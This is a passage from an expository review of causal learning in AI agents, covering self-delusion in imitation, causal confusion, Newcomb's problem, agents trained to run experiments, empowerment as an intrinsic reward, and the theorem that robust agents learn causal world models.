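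Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues showed in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) that a model can also correct itself without an expert, by training on the results of its own actions. They used a padlock with 15 switches, where the first ten digits of the code were always the same and the last five changed from game to game. The model first learned from games played by experts who knew the whole code, so the lock opened as soon as the expert had finished. When the model played, it had to guess the last five digits, but it still predicted that the lock would open.

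Douglas and colleagues then trained the model on its own games, with a label for whether the lock had opened. The gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 means no gap. It opened the lock 17 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent before this training. A model that had learned only from random play almost never opened it. The model therefore gained most of its skill from expert records and learned how often it would fail from its own games.

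Douglas and colleagues also describe a related mistake about future actions. Suppose a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who pick at random, then chooses its first card in the same proportions as the winners did. A random player who starts with a diamond wins only a quarter of the time, so two thirds of winners started with a heart, and the model starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But the model would win every time it started with a diamond, because it would go on to pick two more.

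Training the model on its own winning games gradually fixes this. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the best policy if the model initially gives every action a nonzero probability. Two rounds of this training raised a model's average score in tic-tac-toe from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first against a random opponent, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½.

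### Language models and their own words

A language model writes by predicting the next word, adding it to the text and predicting again. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that the text doesn't state. Douglas and colleagues describe a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a human writer names Maxwell as the author, that is good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper. If the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence, it will go on to write confidently about Maxwell's paper.

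In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how language models respond to their own earlier answers. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then asked it to keep a running total as the words came up one by one. They replaced some of the model's earlier answers with wrong ones, and scored each addition separately so that an early mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Even so, the more wrong answers a model could see in its history, the more new mistakes it made at turn 100.

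Larger models did better with a correct history, but wrong answers in the history still affected them. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may have weakened the tendency to continue a text in the same style, or that the models may not use their earlier answers, since their reasoning never mentioned them. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason first. Task difficulty matters too. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that increased by one each turn stayed correct where the running total had failed.

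These results are consistent with self-delusion if θ represents the kind of writer who produced the text, since wrong answers are evidence of a careless writer. But a model that merely copied the pattern of its recent answers would behave the same way.

The other experiment is closer to the two boxes. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then answer again with their first answer either visible or hidden. Each model answered every question under several conditions, some of which included advice, supposedly from another model. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its mind 13 percent of the time when it could see its first answer and 33 percent when it couldn't.

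When there was no advice, seeing its own answer gave the model no new information about the city, but it became overconfident by 21 percentage points on average. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. The model wasn't just copying the answer it saw. In a simpler task, choosing the even one of two numbers, Kumaran and colleagues showed it a wrong answer as if it were its own, and it switched to the other number 75 percent of the time. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones, so reasoning doesn't always remove the effect.

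Self-delusion can't explain all of these results. Gemma also overreacted to advice that contradicted it, lowering its confidence about two and a half times as much as Bayes' rule would. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) found that language models learned more from results that were better than expected than from results that were worse. This bias disappeared when the task didn't present the choices as the model's own. The models treated their own choices differently from other events, but not in the way the do-rule requires.

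### Copying the brake light

Imitation can also fail because the learner has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from the same human driver, except that one also sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network that can't see the light drives well, but the other learns to brake when the light is on, which is too late because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

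This *causal confusion* is hard to spot in the records. Suppose the video has ten frames per second, and the driver brakes once a minute for two seconds. The rule "brake if the light was on in the last frame" is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which is 2 frames out of 600, so it predicts the driver correctly 99.7 percent of the time. But a car that follows this rule will never start to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

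De Haan and colleagues tested this in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by letting the learner see the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. The learners still predicted the expert almost perfectly, but they either needed many more demonstrations to perform well or never performed well. In Pong, a learner that saw the number predicted the expert better but played worse.

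They also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A program given its car's past positions predicted the human driver's actions better than one without them. When it drove, though, it covered little more than half the distance the other program did and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely.

The remedy is to find out which variables the expert really responds to:

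1. Divide what the learner sees into separate variables, such as the ball, the paddles and the number on the screen.
2. Train one network to imitate the expert while hiding a random set of variables each time, so that it learns a policy for every possible set of causes.
3. Let the network act using one of these sets, and record the total reward. Alternatively, ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies disagree most.
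4. Make the sets that did well more likely, and repeat.

De Haan and colleagues call this *targeted intervention*. The network's actions determine its next inputs, so a policy that relies on the brake light soon does badly.

In the two control tasks, the method found the true causes within tens of trial runs. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on one of them. In Pong and one other game, the method matched a learner that had never seen the number. Asking the expert worked in the control tasks but not in the games. The method did worse when the variables were mixed together, so it depends on the learner finding the right variables first. The more successful version also uses rewards, which someone who has only recordings may not have.

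In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented a method that changes the state in which a task starts and uses the results to decide which variables to hide from the learner. The method needs neither rewards nor questions to the expert. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a variable that influences the expert, and demonstrated it on two simple control tasks.

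Hiding the past can make imitation worse. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), robots that imitated experts did better when they could see more of the past, in four simulated benchmarks and in real tasks. The experts' actions had depended on what happened earlier, so a robot that saw only the present couldn't tell what the expert was trying to do. A record of the past can contain both the reasons for an action and its by-products.

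The same confusion can affect the reward function a program learns. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, reports that Tien and colleagues trained robots' reward functions on people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Even after many comparisons, the learned rewards often depended on features that were only correlated with what people liked.

Causal confusion and self-delusion overlap. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes both in terms of hidden causes, such as a hazard that makes the driver brake and so turns on the light. More data can sometimes fix causal confusion, but not self-delusion. If the pedestrian is visible in the video, enough examples of drivers starting to brake can teach the network to watch for pedestrians. In the two-box example, no number of recordings will reveal what the expert knew.

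### Is deciding the same as intervening?

The do-rule assumes that an agent's own choice carries no information about what caused it. Philosophers have argued about this assumption for decades using Newcomb's problem, which Stern describes in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*. A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the closed box or take both. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that one, and left it empty if she predicted that they would take both.

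Suppose she is right 99 percent of the time. *Evidential* decision theorists count the act as evidence about the prediction. Taking one box then has an expected value of

0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000,

and taking both has an expected value of

0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

Causal decision theorists reply that the money is already there or not, and the person's choice can't change that. If the closed box is full with probability p, taking only that box yields p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both yields $1,000 more, whatever p is.

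Glymour and Meek argued in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree less about rational choice than about what a decision is. Both can choose whatever makes good results most probable. In Newcomb's problem, evidential theorists calculate the probability of getting the million given that the person takes one box, while causal theorists calculate it given an intervention that makes the person take one box. Such an intervention disconnects the choice from the character traits that the predictor used, so the choice isn't evidence about the prediction.

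One objection is that the predictor's success shows that people in this situation are not intervening. The causal side's best answer is in Stern's *The Chances of Choices*, which argues that a choice is genuine only if it doesn't depend on the other factors in the problem, and that the rules of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, people should decide as if they were intervening, even if they probably aren't.

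The evidential side's strongest argument is "Why ain'cha rich?" People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, while those who take both leave with a thousand. According to the summary in PhilPapers' *Causal Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price pointed out that everyone can know in advance which choice has the better return. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, replies that doing well because of one's opportunities is different from doing well because of one's decisions. Those who take one box are richer because the predictor gave them a full box, and any of them could have had $1,000 more by taking both. An evidential theorist can answer that their disposition to take one box got them that opportunity.

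Schwarz argues in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* that causal theorists shouldn't rely on interventions. Suppose a robot's program completely determines its choice, and a predictor sometimes errs only because she can't read the whole program. Then nothing independent of the program could set the choice, so no intervention is available, but the robot still has to decide. A random electrical twitch in a person's muscles would count as an intervention, but it wouldn't be the person's decision.

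Even an intervention can be evidence about something it doesn't affect. Stern imagines two forecasters, one of whom is right. One gives an 80 percent chance of rain in New Orleans and of bad air in Shanghai, and the other gives 40 percent for each. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance of bad air at 60 percent. If it then rains in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes more credible and the chance of bad air rises to 67 percent, although neither city's weather affects the other's. Schwarz shows that the same can happen with a person's own decision. If someone is unsure how likely they were to decide as they did, deciding can raise their probability for an outcome the decision doesn't affect from 50 to 82 percent.

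Schwarz's solution is to fix the probability of each causal hypothesis before considering any act, and then calculate what each act would lead to under each hypothesis. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the closed box is full and that it is empty. Under either one, taking both boxes gains $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, so causal theorists can recommend taking both without mentioning interventions. Stern keeps interventions but adds the condition that people who make a genuine choice know exactly how likely they were to choose each option.

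That condition doesn't cover cases in which someone already knows an effect of their choice. In another of Stern's examples, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Either smoking or a genetic disorder could cause this, and the disorder is more dangerous. Birth weight is a collider, so once she knows it, deciding to smoke is evidence against the disorder, even if her decision is an intervention. But smoking can't change the baby's genes, so causal theorists don't want to recommend it. Stern can avoid this result by also requiring that every option in a genuine choice was equally likely, but he admits this may be too strict.

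For an agent that learns, the dispute affects beliefs as well as choices. Suppose half of all closed boxes are full, and someone has taken one but not yet opened it. Both sides agree that the box almost certainly contains a million dollars. The do-rule from the prize-and-frog example would leave the probability at one half, which is wrong because the traits that led to the choice also led to the prediction. An agent can correctly leave out the term for its own action only when nothing that influenced the action also influenced what the agent wants to know, as when it picks at random between the prize and the frog.

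A bandit learner that played Newcomb's problem many times, against a predictor who could foresee even its random picks, would learn to take only the opaque box. A causal theorist would say that it had mistaken a correlation for an effect, like the agent that held the barometer's needle high to prevent storms. But the bandit learner would keep getting the million dollars it expected, while the barometer agent got more storms than it expected.

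## Training agents to experiment

In most of the methods described so far, people write both the rule for choosing experiments, such as expected information gain, and the rule for drawing conclusions from the results. Researchers have also tried to train networks to learn both, either from reward or by copying an expert.

### Four experiments and a quiz

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019). Like Lansdell, they used meta-learning, but their agent faced a new five-variable causal graph in every episode. Each possible arrow had a strength of 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no arrow. A variable's value was the sum of its parents' values, each multiplied by the strength of its arrow, plus a little noise. One variable without parents was always hidden, so it could confound the other four.

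In each of the first four steps of a five-step episode, the agent picked a visible variable, the program set it to 5, and the agent observed the resulting values of the others. In the fifth step, the quiz, the program set a random visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as the reward. Picking at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0. To do better, the agent has to have learned how that variable affects the others.

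The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. It got no reward for the experiments themselves, and nobody told it anything about causes. After training, Dasgupta and colleagues froze the network's connections and tested it on 408 graphs it had never seen, including every relabelling of each graph. The agent had four steps to learn about each test graph and had to keep what it learned in its memory.

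Networks that chose their own interventions earned significantly more reward than networks whose interventions were random. Much of the advantage could come from not repeating an experiment, which doesn't require a sophisticated strategy. Four steps are just enough to try each visible variable once, but four random picks cover all of them only 9 percent of the time.

Dasgupta and colleagues also compared interventions with *conditional observations*, in which the agent still picked a variable but saw the undisturbed system when that variable happened to equal 5. Overall, interventions had only a marginal advantage (p = 0.06, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of data were equally useful). The advantage was clear when the quiz variable shared a hidden cause with another variable (p = 10⁻⁵).

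Two graphs from this family show why. In one of them, the hidden variable H affects A, B and C:

A = H + noise

B = −H + noise

C = H − A + noise.

In the other graph, B and C swap equations. The visible variables have the same joint distribution in both graphs, and B and C both average −2.5 when A happens to equal 5. But if the agent sets A to 5, only the variable that A affects falls to about −5. When the quiz then sets A to −5, that variable rises to about 5 and the other stays near 0. An agent that has only observed the variables must guess which one will rise, and earns 2.5 on average.

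### What the network may have learned

Even with conditional observations, the network earned more than any agent could from correlations alone (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). This advantage appeared only when the quiz variable had parents, the case in which setting a variable has different implications from observing it. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* describes the agents as having learned "to perform do-calculus".

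Inferring causal direction is easier in this task than it sounds, because every variable has the same amount of noise. If A causes B with strength 1, B averages 5 when A equals 5, but A averages only 2.5 when B equals 5. You can therefore infer the direction from observations alone, which isn't true of two variables in general. A network could learn to do this from the averages without using anything like Pearl's three rules.

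An agent that can intervene also has a shortcut. The system is linear, so lowering a variable to −5 has the opposite effect to raising it to 5. The agent can set each variable to 5 once and remember the results. In the quiz, it picks whichever variable was lowest when the quiz variable was at 5. This rule uses real causal effects, but the agent doesn't have to work out which arrows produce them.

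In a third version, the quiz asked which variable would have been highest in the last experiment if the program had set a different variable to −5. The noise was the same as in that experiment, so the agent could estimate it from what it had seen. These agents did better than agents without the repeated noise (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), but only when several variables tied for the highest average and the noise decided between them. One would expect this pattern from abduction, action and prediction.

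All of this evidence comes from the networks' choices and rewards. The networks behaved correctly on new graphs of a familiar kind, and they changed their choices in the cases where a causal reasoner would. Dasgupta and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for a representation of the graph, so several different internal procedures could have produced these results.

### Learning from other people's experiments

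Dasgupta and colleagues' networks acted throughout their training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could instead learn how to experiment from records of others' actions, and then run its own experiments.

The training records came from an expert program that worked with five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and measured what changed. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E, and chose the best intervention. The agent learned only to predict the expert's next action. In the 1,277 graph structures used for training, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, the agent acted for itself on graphs where E depended mainly on D.

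The agent earned close to the best possible reward, including when the right answer was to intervene on D. Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with those of four simpler rules. One rule repeated the experiment that had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another repeated the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, reversing its sign if the change had been downward, much like the shortcut in Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz. The other two used correlations. The agent agreed with the expert significantly more often than with any of these rules, so it was probably not just following one of them.

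Unlike the expert in the prize and frog example, this expert learned about the graph from experiments that were in the records, so the agent could see everything the expert's final choice depended on.

The agent still had to experiment during the test to do well. When Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the undisturbed system before pursuing the goal, it did much worse, and worse still when it couldn't watch at all. It also coped less well with new graphs when its training records covered 428 structures instead of 1,277, and it coped poorly when they covered 195. An agent trained on linear systems earned more than 75 percent of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

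In these tests, the agent could copy a fixed routine of trying every variable. Lampinen and colleagues therefore ran another test with ten variables, of which only five mattered in each episode. A signal marked the relevant five, and the expert experimented only on those. The agent learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen. Because of the signal, it still didn't have to discover which variables were relevant.

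Pearl argued in 2018 that a system trained only to fit observed data can't get beyond the level of seeing. Lampinen and colleagues replied that data from an experiment remain interventional when someone else reads about it. They are right about what the data contain, and their reply is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the data include interventions and the agent performs more of its own.

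### How explanations help

A harder task took place in a room of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined the reward, and the agent had to pick up an object that was unique in that feature to earn it. It could use a magic wand to change an object's colour, for example, and then pick up the object that had become unique to see whether colour determined the reward. After three such experiments, it had to choose, without using the wand, among objects that were each unique in a different feature.

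During training, the agent also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for example that shape was the feature that mattered. It learned the task from the expert's records and succeeded with new combinations of features, but it learned and generalised less well when trained without the explanations.

Explanations can even determine which feature an agent uses when the rewards don't. In another version, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards didn't show which feature counted. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. The agents learned which feature to use from the explanations rather than discovering it themselves, so misleading explanations would presumably have misled them.

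Lampinen and colleagues then turned the task into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could apply the strategy to the third feature, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The prompts were the best of ten candidates, and the model did well only when the experiments in them followed a fixed order.

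Lampinen and colleagues caution that these results come from small graphs without cycles, a narrow choice of experiments, and, for the five-variable task, a network with exactly the right number of inputs and outputs. They expect agents that also act during training to learn more robust strategies. Kosoy and colleagues had earlier found that imitation did poorly at learning about causes, and that a more elaborate method did somewhat better only when it was forced to explore.

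### A reward for control

Outside a laboratory, an agent rarely has a quiz or an expert to learn from. Researchers have therefore looked for an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent can calculate for itself and which leads it to explore. Many such rewards encourage curiosity by favouring whatever the agent finds new or hard to predict. The usual objection is the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent may watch a screen of static forever because every frame is new.

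*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, rewards control instead. It uses the *mutual information* between an action A and what the agent senses next, S′, which is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Empowerment is the highest value this can take, over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions:

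empowerment = max over P(a) of I(A; S′).

A light switch with two reliable settings gives 1 bit, and a dial with eight reliable brightness levels gives 3. If the dial picks one of the eight levels at random whenever someone turns it, the outcome is just as varied, but the action doesn't help predict it, so the dial gives 0 bits. Static on a television also gives 0. (Expected information gain about a causal graph wouldn't reward static either, if the agent's hypotheses allow for noise. The problem affects cruder measures of curiosity, such as how wrong the agent's last prediction was.)

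In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (2024), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that empowerment links two traditions that developed separately. She starts from the manipulability view of causation, since an agent that seeks empowerment also looks for things it can change by acting. She concludes that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases an agent's empowerment, and that increasing its empowerment makes its causal model more accurate, even if the model is only implicit. An agent might also avoid searching an enormous number of graphs by starting with the relations it can control.

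Empowerment explains the barometer case well. An agent that can move the needle controls the reading but not the storm, so a reward for control leads it to the true effect of its action. Empowerment explains less well how an agent would learn that the moon causes the tides, because knowing this gives nobody control over them. Gopnik answers that the intervention can be theoretical, but an agent can't be rewarded for control it will never have.

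Empowerment can also increase without any gain in causal knowledge, as when a robot gets a longer arm. An action can control an outcome through an unexpected mechanism, as when giving patients an inert drug helps them recover. Gains in empowerment and causal knowledge often occur together, but neither guarantees the other.

Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, accept part of this in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). They grant that deliberate actions are not always ideal interventions and that neither formalism fully captures the link. In reinforcement learning, empowerment is usually a property of the environment's state, so an agent doesn't gain empowerment just by improving its own model.

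### Babies, children and star machines

Some of the evidence for empowerment in people comes from babies who can move a mobile by kicking. According to Yiu and colleagues, babies as young as three months vary their kicks and watch what happens. In similar experiments, babies kept acting even when they had almost stopped looking at the result, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked. They smiled and cooed when their actions produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. In a more recent study, they alternated between kicking and keeping still, which moves the mobile less but is a good way to find out what kicking does.

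Toddlers also learn from other people's actions before they learn from events that nobody seems to cause. In one experiment, two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car against a block, which turned on a light. When asked to turn on the light, they pushed the car against the block. If they had seen the car move by itself, they looked towards the light when the car hit the block but didn't try to push the car. Children generally begin to draw such conclusions from correlations alone at about four.

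Yiu and colleagues tested the idea more directly with 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults. Each person saw three machines that turned a star into another star. One always made the same size. Another made a size that matched the slot in which the star went. A third made all three sizes, but at random. The machine with matching sizes therefore offered both variety and control. Each machine then got an extra small slot, and the participants had to make an extra small star and choose which machine to keep:

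| Task | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used the extra small slot on the matching machine | 46% | 81% |
| Kept the matching machine to make new things | 49% | 75% |
| Kept the matching machine to play with | 31% | 59% |

Random guessing would be right one time in three. Both groups did better than that when they had something to make, and they also applied what they had learned to hats and to the brightness of light bulbs. In a further study, one machine controlled size and varied brightness at random, and another did the reverse. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 percent of children and 80 percent of adults chose the one that controlled size.

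These results are good evidence that children notice and use the features they can control, but weaker evidence that control is a reward in itself. Anyone who wants an extra small star has a practical reason to choose the machine that lets them control the size. The question about play is closer to a test of intrinsic reward, and the children showed no clear preference on it. Yiu and colleagues suggest that children's greater interest in the random machine may reflect curiosity about new information, or just noisier answers.

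### Larger environments

Empowerment is hard to calculate when an agent has many possible actions and sees images instead of a few variables, so programmers use substitutes. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common one. The agent receives a random label, acts, and earns a reward if another part of the program can work out the label from what happened, so it develops a distinct behaviour for each label. *CAIMAN* (2025) applies a related idea to robots that have to move around and handle objects, and rewards them for situations where their actions influence what happens next.

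Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, put Gopnik's two-way link into a program. It alternates between two tasks:

1. Use the data collected so far to estimate which variables and actions affect which others.
2. Explore in a way that should increase control according to that causal model, and collect more data.

Cao and colleagues tested this on simulated chemical and physical systems, a robot arm and tasks with camera images. In the simplest chemical systems, existing methods already found nearly every arrow. In the most densely connected system, adding the new exploration raised the share of true arrows found from 92 to 97 percent with one method of causal discovery, and from 79 to 90 percent with another. The program also learned to complete tasks with less experience.

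It is less clear that empowerment was responsible. To simplify the calculation, the program actually rewards the agent for exploring where the causal model's predictions differ from those of a model that includes every possible connection. This is a sensible way to look for mistakes in the causal model, but the difference in predictions doesn't measure how much control the agent has. Cao and colleagues also note that their method assumes the rules of the environment don't change.

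*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) addresses environments where the causal links depend on the situation. It rewards the agent for reaching states where the agent is uncertain about the links, then has it intervene to test them. Because the reward depends on the agent's uncertainty rather than on how much it expects to learn, the agent could keep returning to links that its experiments can't settle. *Delay-Empowered Causal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the causal links an agent has discovered to organise a complex task into levels, which reduces the need for a detailed model of the environment.

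Other researchers have extended Dasgupta and colleagues' approach, in which an agent learns to explore by being trained on reward. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), a network with no special reward for exploring did better than Thompson sampling on a three-armed bandit. It needed to play the same bandit many times in a row, so that what it learned early stayed useful. Its performance fell sharply when the bandit changed more often.

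Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model on games and online shopping tasks that it could attempt up to three times. Part of the reward for a later success went to the earlier attempts, so a failure that revealed something useful could still pay off. After each failure, the model wrote itself a note about what to do differently. The table gives its success rates alongside those of the best ordinary reinforcement learning method:

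| Task | Ordinary: first attempt | Ordinary: within three | New method: first attempt | New method: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 42% | 44% | 42% | 56% |
| Minesweeper | 52% | 55% | 44% | 74% |
| Shopping | 73% | 75% | 68% | 89% |

In Minesweeper and shopping, the model succeeded less often on the first attempt but more than made up for it on later ones. It also succeeded more often on two kinds of household task it hadn't been trained on, 81 percent of the time instead of 58 on one and 50 percent instead of 36 on the other. Training took about twice as long. These tasks reward gathering information in general, but none tests whether the model can find a causal graph. In Minesweeper, for example, clicking on a square reveals what is there but doesn't change where the mines are.

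ACE, the language model that learned to choose interventions, is closer to Dasgupta and colleagues' original task. To check how much its training contributed, Cooper and Velasquez replaced its proposals with random ones, but still tried out each set and kept the best. The average error rose from 0.92 to 2.10, about the same as the error from intervening on each variable in turn. They also removed a small reward for trying a variety of variables and values. ACE then settled on a single variable, and its error rose to 2.82, worse than choosing interventions at random.

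## Whether a capable agent must have a causal model

Dasgupta and colleagues trained networks that behaved like causal reasoners, but nobody knows whether those networks had causal models. A proof could settle part of the question by showing that any agent, whatever its design, must learn a causal model to cope with a changing environment.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem*, which shows only that some optimal controller responds to each state of a system in a fixed way. People usually summarise it as the claim that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem doesn't establish this, since a controller that always did the same thing would also respond to each state in a fixed way. They proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough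 set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

### The robust-agents theorem

In this setup, an agent makes one decision and receives a *utility*, a number that measures how good the result is. The utility depends on the decision and on some of the environment's variables. The agent may observe a few of these variables before it decides. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent how. The agent then chooses a policy for the changed environment without practising there first.

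A *local intervention* changes a variable's value in a way that takes no account of any other variable:

do(V = f(V)).

If f always gives the same value, the intervention is a hard intervention. If f(v) = v + 5, it is the shift intervention that added 5 milligrams to every dose. For a yes-or-no variable, f can also swap the two values. Richens and Everitt don't use every soft intervention, because making X depend on Y would create a cycle if X already caused Y. To avoid such cycles, whoever chose the interventions would have to know part of the graph in advance.

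A *mixture* of local interventions carries out each one with a fixed probability. If it carries out intervention σ_i with probability p_i, then

P(v; mixture) = Σ_i p_i × P(v; σ_i).

Adding random noise to a dose, for example, is a mixture of shifts.

The theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect any environment variable that affects the utility, and in which no single policy is best for every distribution of the environment's variables. For almost all such tasks, the agent's best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. Recovering the graph and probabilities from these policies also requires knowing what the variables are and how the utility depends on them.

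"Almost all" leaves out some finely balanced cases. Suppose X affects the spread of Y but not its average, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X then never changes which decision is best, so we can't learn anything about X from the agent's decisions.

### Reading a model off the flip points

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables. In their medical version, a doctor decides whether to give a patient pain relief, and X and Y are diseases that nobody can observe directly. Suppose the benefit of pain relief, minus its cost, is as follows (the numbers are invented), and withholding it always has a utility of 0:

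| Patient's diseases | Utility of pain relief |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1 |
| Only Y | +1 |
| Only X | +2 |
| Both | +4 |

Suppose also that X makes Y more likely. Y occurs in 25 percent of patients without X and 50 percent of patients with X. The doctor makes the best decision under every intervention. Someone who knows the table, but not these percentages, can recover them from the doctor's decisions:

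1. Ask what the doctor would do under do(X = 0), which removes X from every patient. Pain relief has an average utility of 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5, so the doctor withholds it.
2. Use the table to find an intervention that makes the other decision best. Under do(X = 0, Y = 1), pain relief has a utility of +1.
3. Mix the two, with probability q for the first and 1 − q for the second, and ask about many values of q. The doctor gives pain relief when q is below 2/3 and withholds it when q is above 2/3.
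4. At this flip point both decisions are equally good. If b is the unknown average utility of pain relief under do(X = 0), then 2/3 × b + 1/3 × 1 = 0, so b = −0.5.
5. Let p be the probability of Y under do(X = 0). Then b = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1, so p = 0.25.

The same steps work for do(X = 1). The doctor now gives pain relief, so the second intervention must make withholding it best, such as do(X = 0, Y = 0). The doctor's decision changes at q = 1/4, which gives b = 3 and p = 0.50. The probability of Y depends on the value X is set to, so X affects Y. Interventions on Y would give the same probability of X each time, so Y doesn't affect X.

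The method needs only the doctor's answers about what to do under each intervention, so nobody has to infect patients or measure either disease. Causal discovery normally requires measuring the responses of many variables to an intervention.

The proof handles more variables by fixing all but one and calculating how the remaining one depends on each of the others. It starts with the direct causes of the utility and works upstream, using the probabilities already calculated to get the next ones.

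### Imperfect agents and the converse

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also proved a version for agents whose regret is at most δ. If the doctor's regret can be as high as 0.1, the first flip could come between q = 0.60 and q = 0.73. The estimate of p would then be between 17 and 32 percent instead of exactly 25. In general, when δ is small, the errors grow in proportion to it. The method leaves out an arrow if its effect is too weak to distinguish from these errors, but it never adds an arrow that isn't there.

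They tried the method on 1,000 random environments with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. Even when the allowed regret was 30 percent of the difference in average utility between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Instead of trained agents, the test used a program that calculated the best decision and picked at random whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret. The result shows that the recovery method tolerates errors, but leaves open whether training produces agents robust enough for it.

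The converse theorem is easier to prove. An agent with a correct causal model that includes all common causes can find the best policy for any soft intervention and for any utility that depends on the model's variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, regret grows in proportion to the error. So an agent that has learned to adapt while pursuing one goal has also learned enough to pursue other goals that depend on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this could help explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general abilities.

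The theorem also limits what training can achieve. The weather station's records fit two causal directions between pressure and needle. Without a further assumption about the causes, no training method can guarantee that an agent with only those records will adapt well to every intervention on the two variables. The causal hierarchy theorem had already shown that records like these can't determine the effect of every intervention, but it left open whether an agent could choose well without knowing all those effects. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent can't do so if it must adapt to every mixture of local interventions.

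### How far the theorem reaches

That set of interventions is enormous, since mixtures of hard interventions alone can give the environment's variables any joint distribution. No real doctor or program does well under all of these interventions. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that adapts to fewer changes to still have part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't establish which part.

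The condition on the agent's decision is also restrictive. A program that forecasts storms meets it because a forecast doesn't change the weather, but a robot that moves objects doesn't, and neither does any agent that learns by experiment during the task. Richens and Everitt thought they needed the condition mainly to simplify the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version of the theorem for agents whose actions affect their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and work out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

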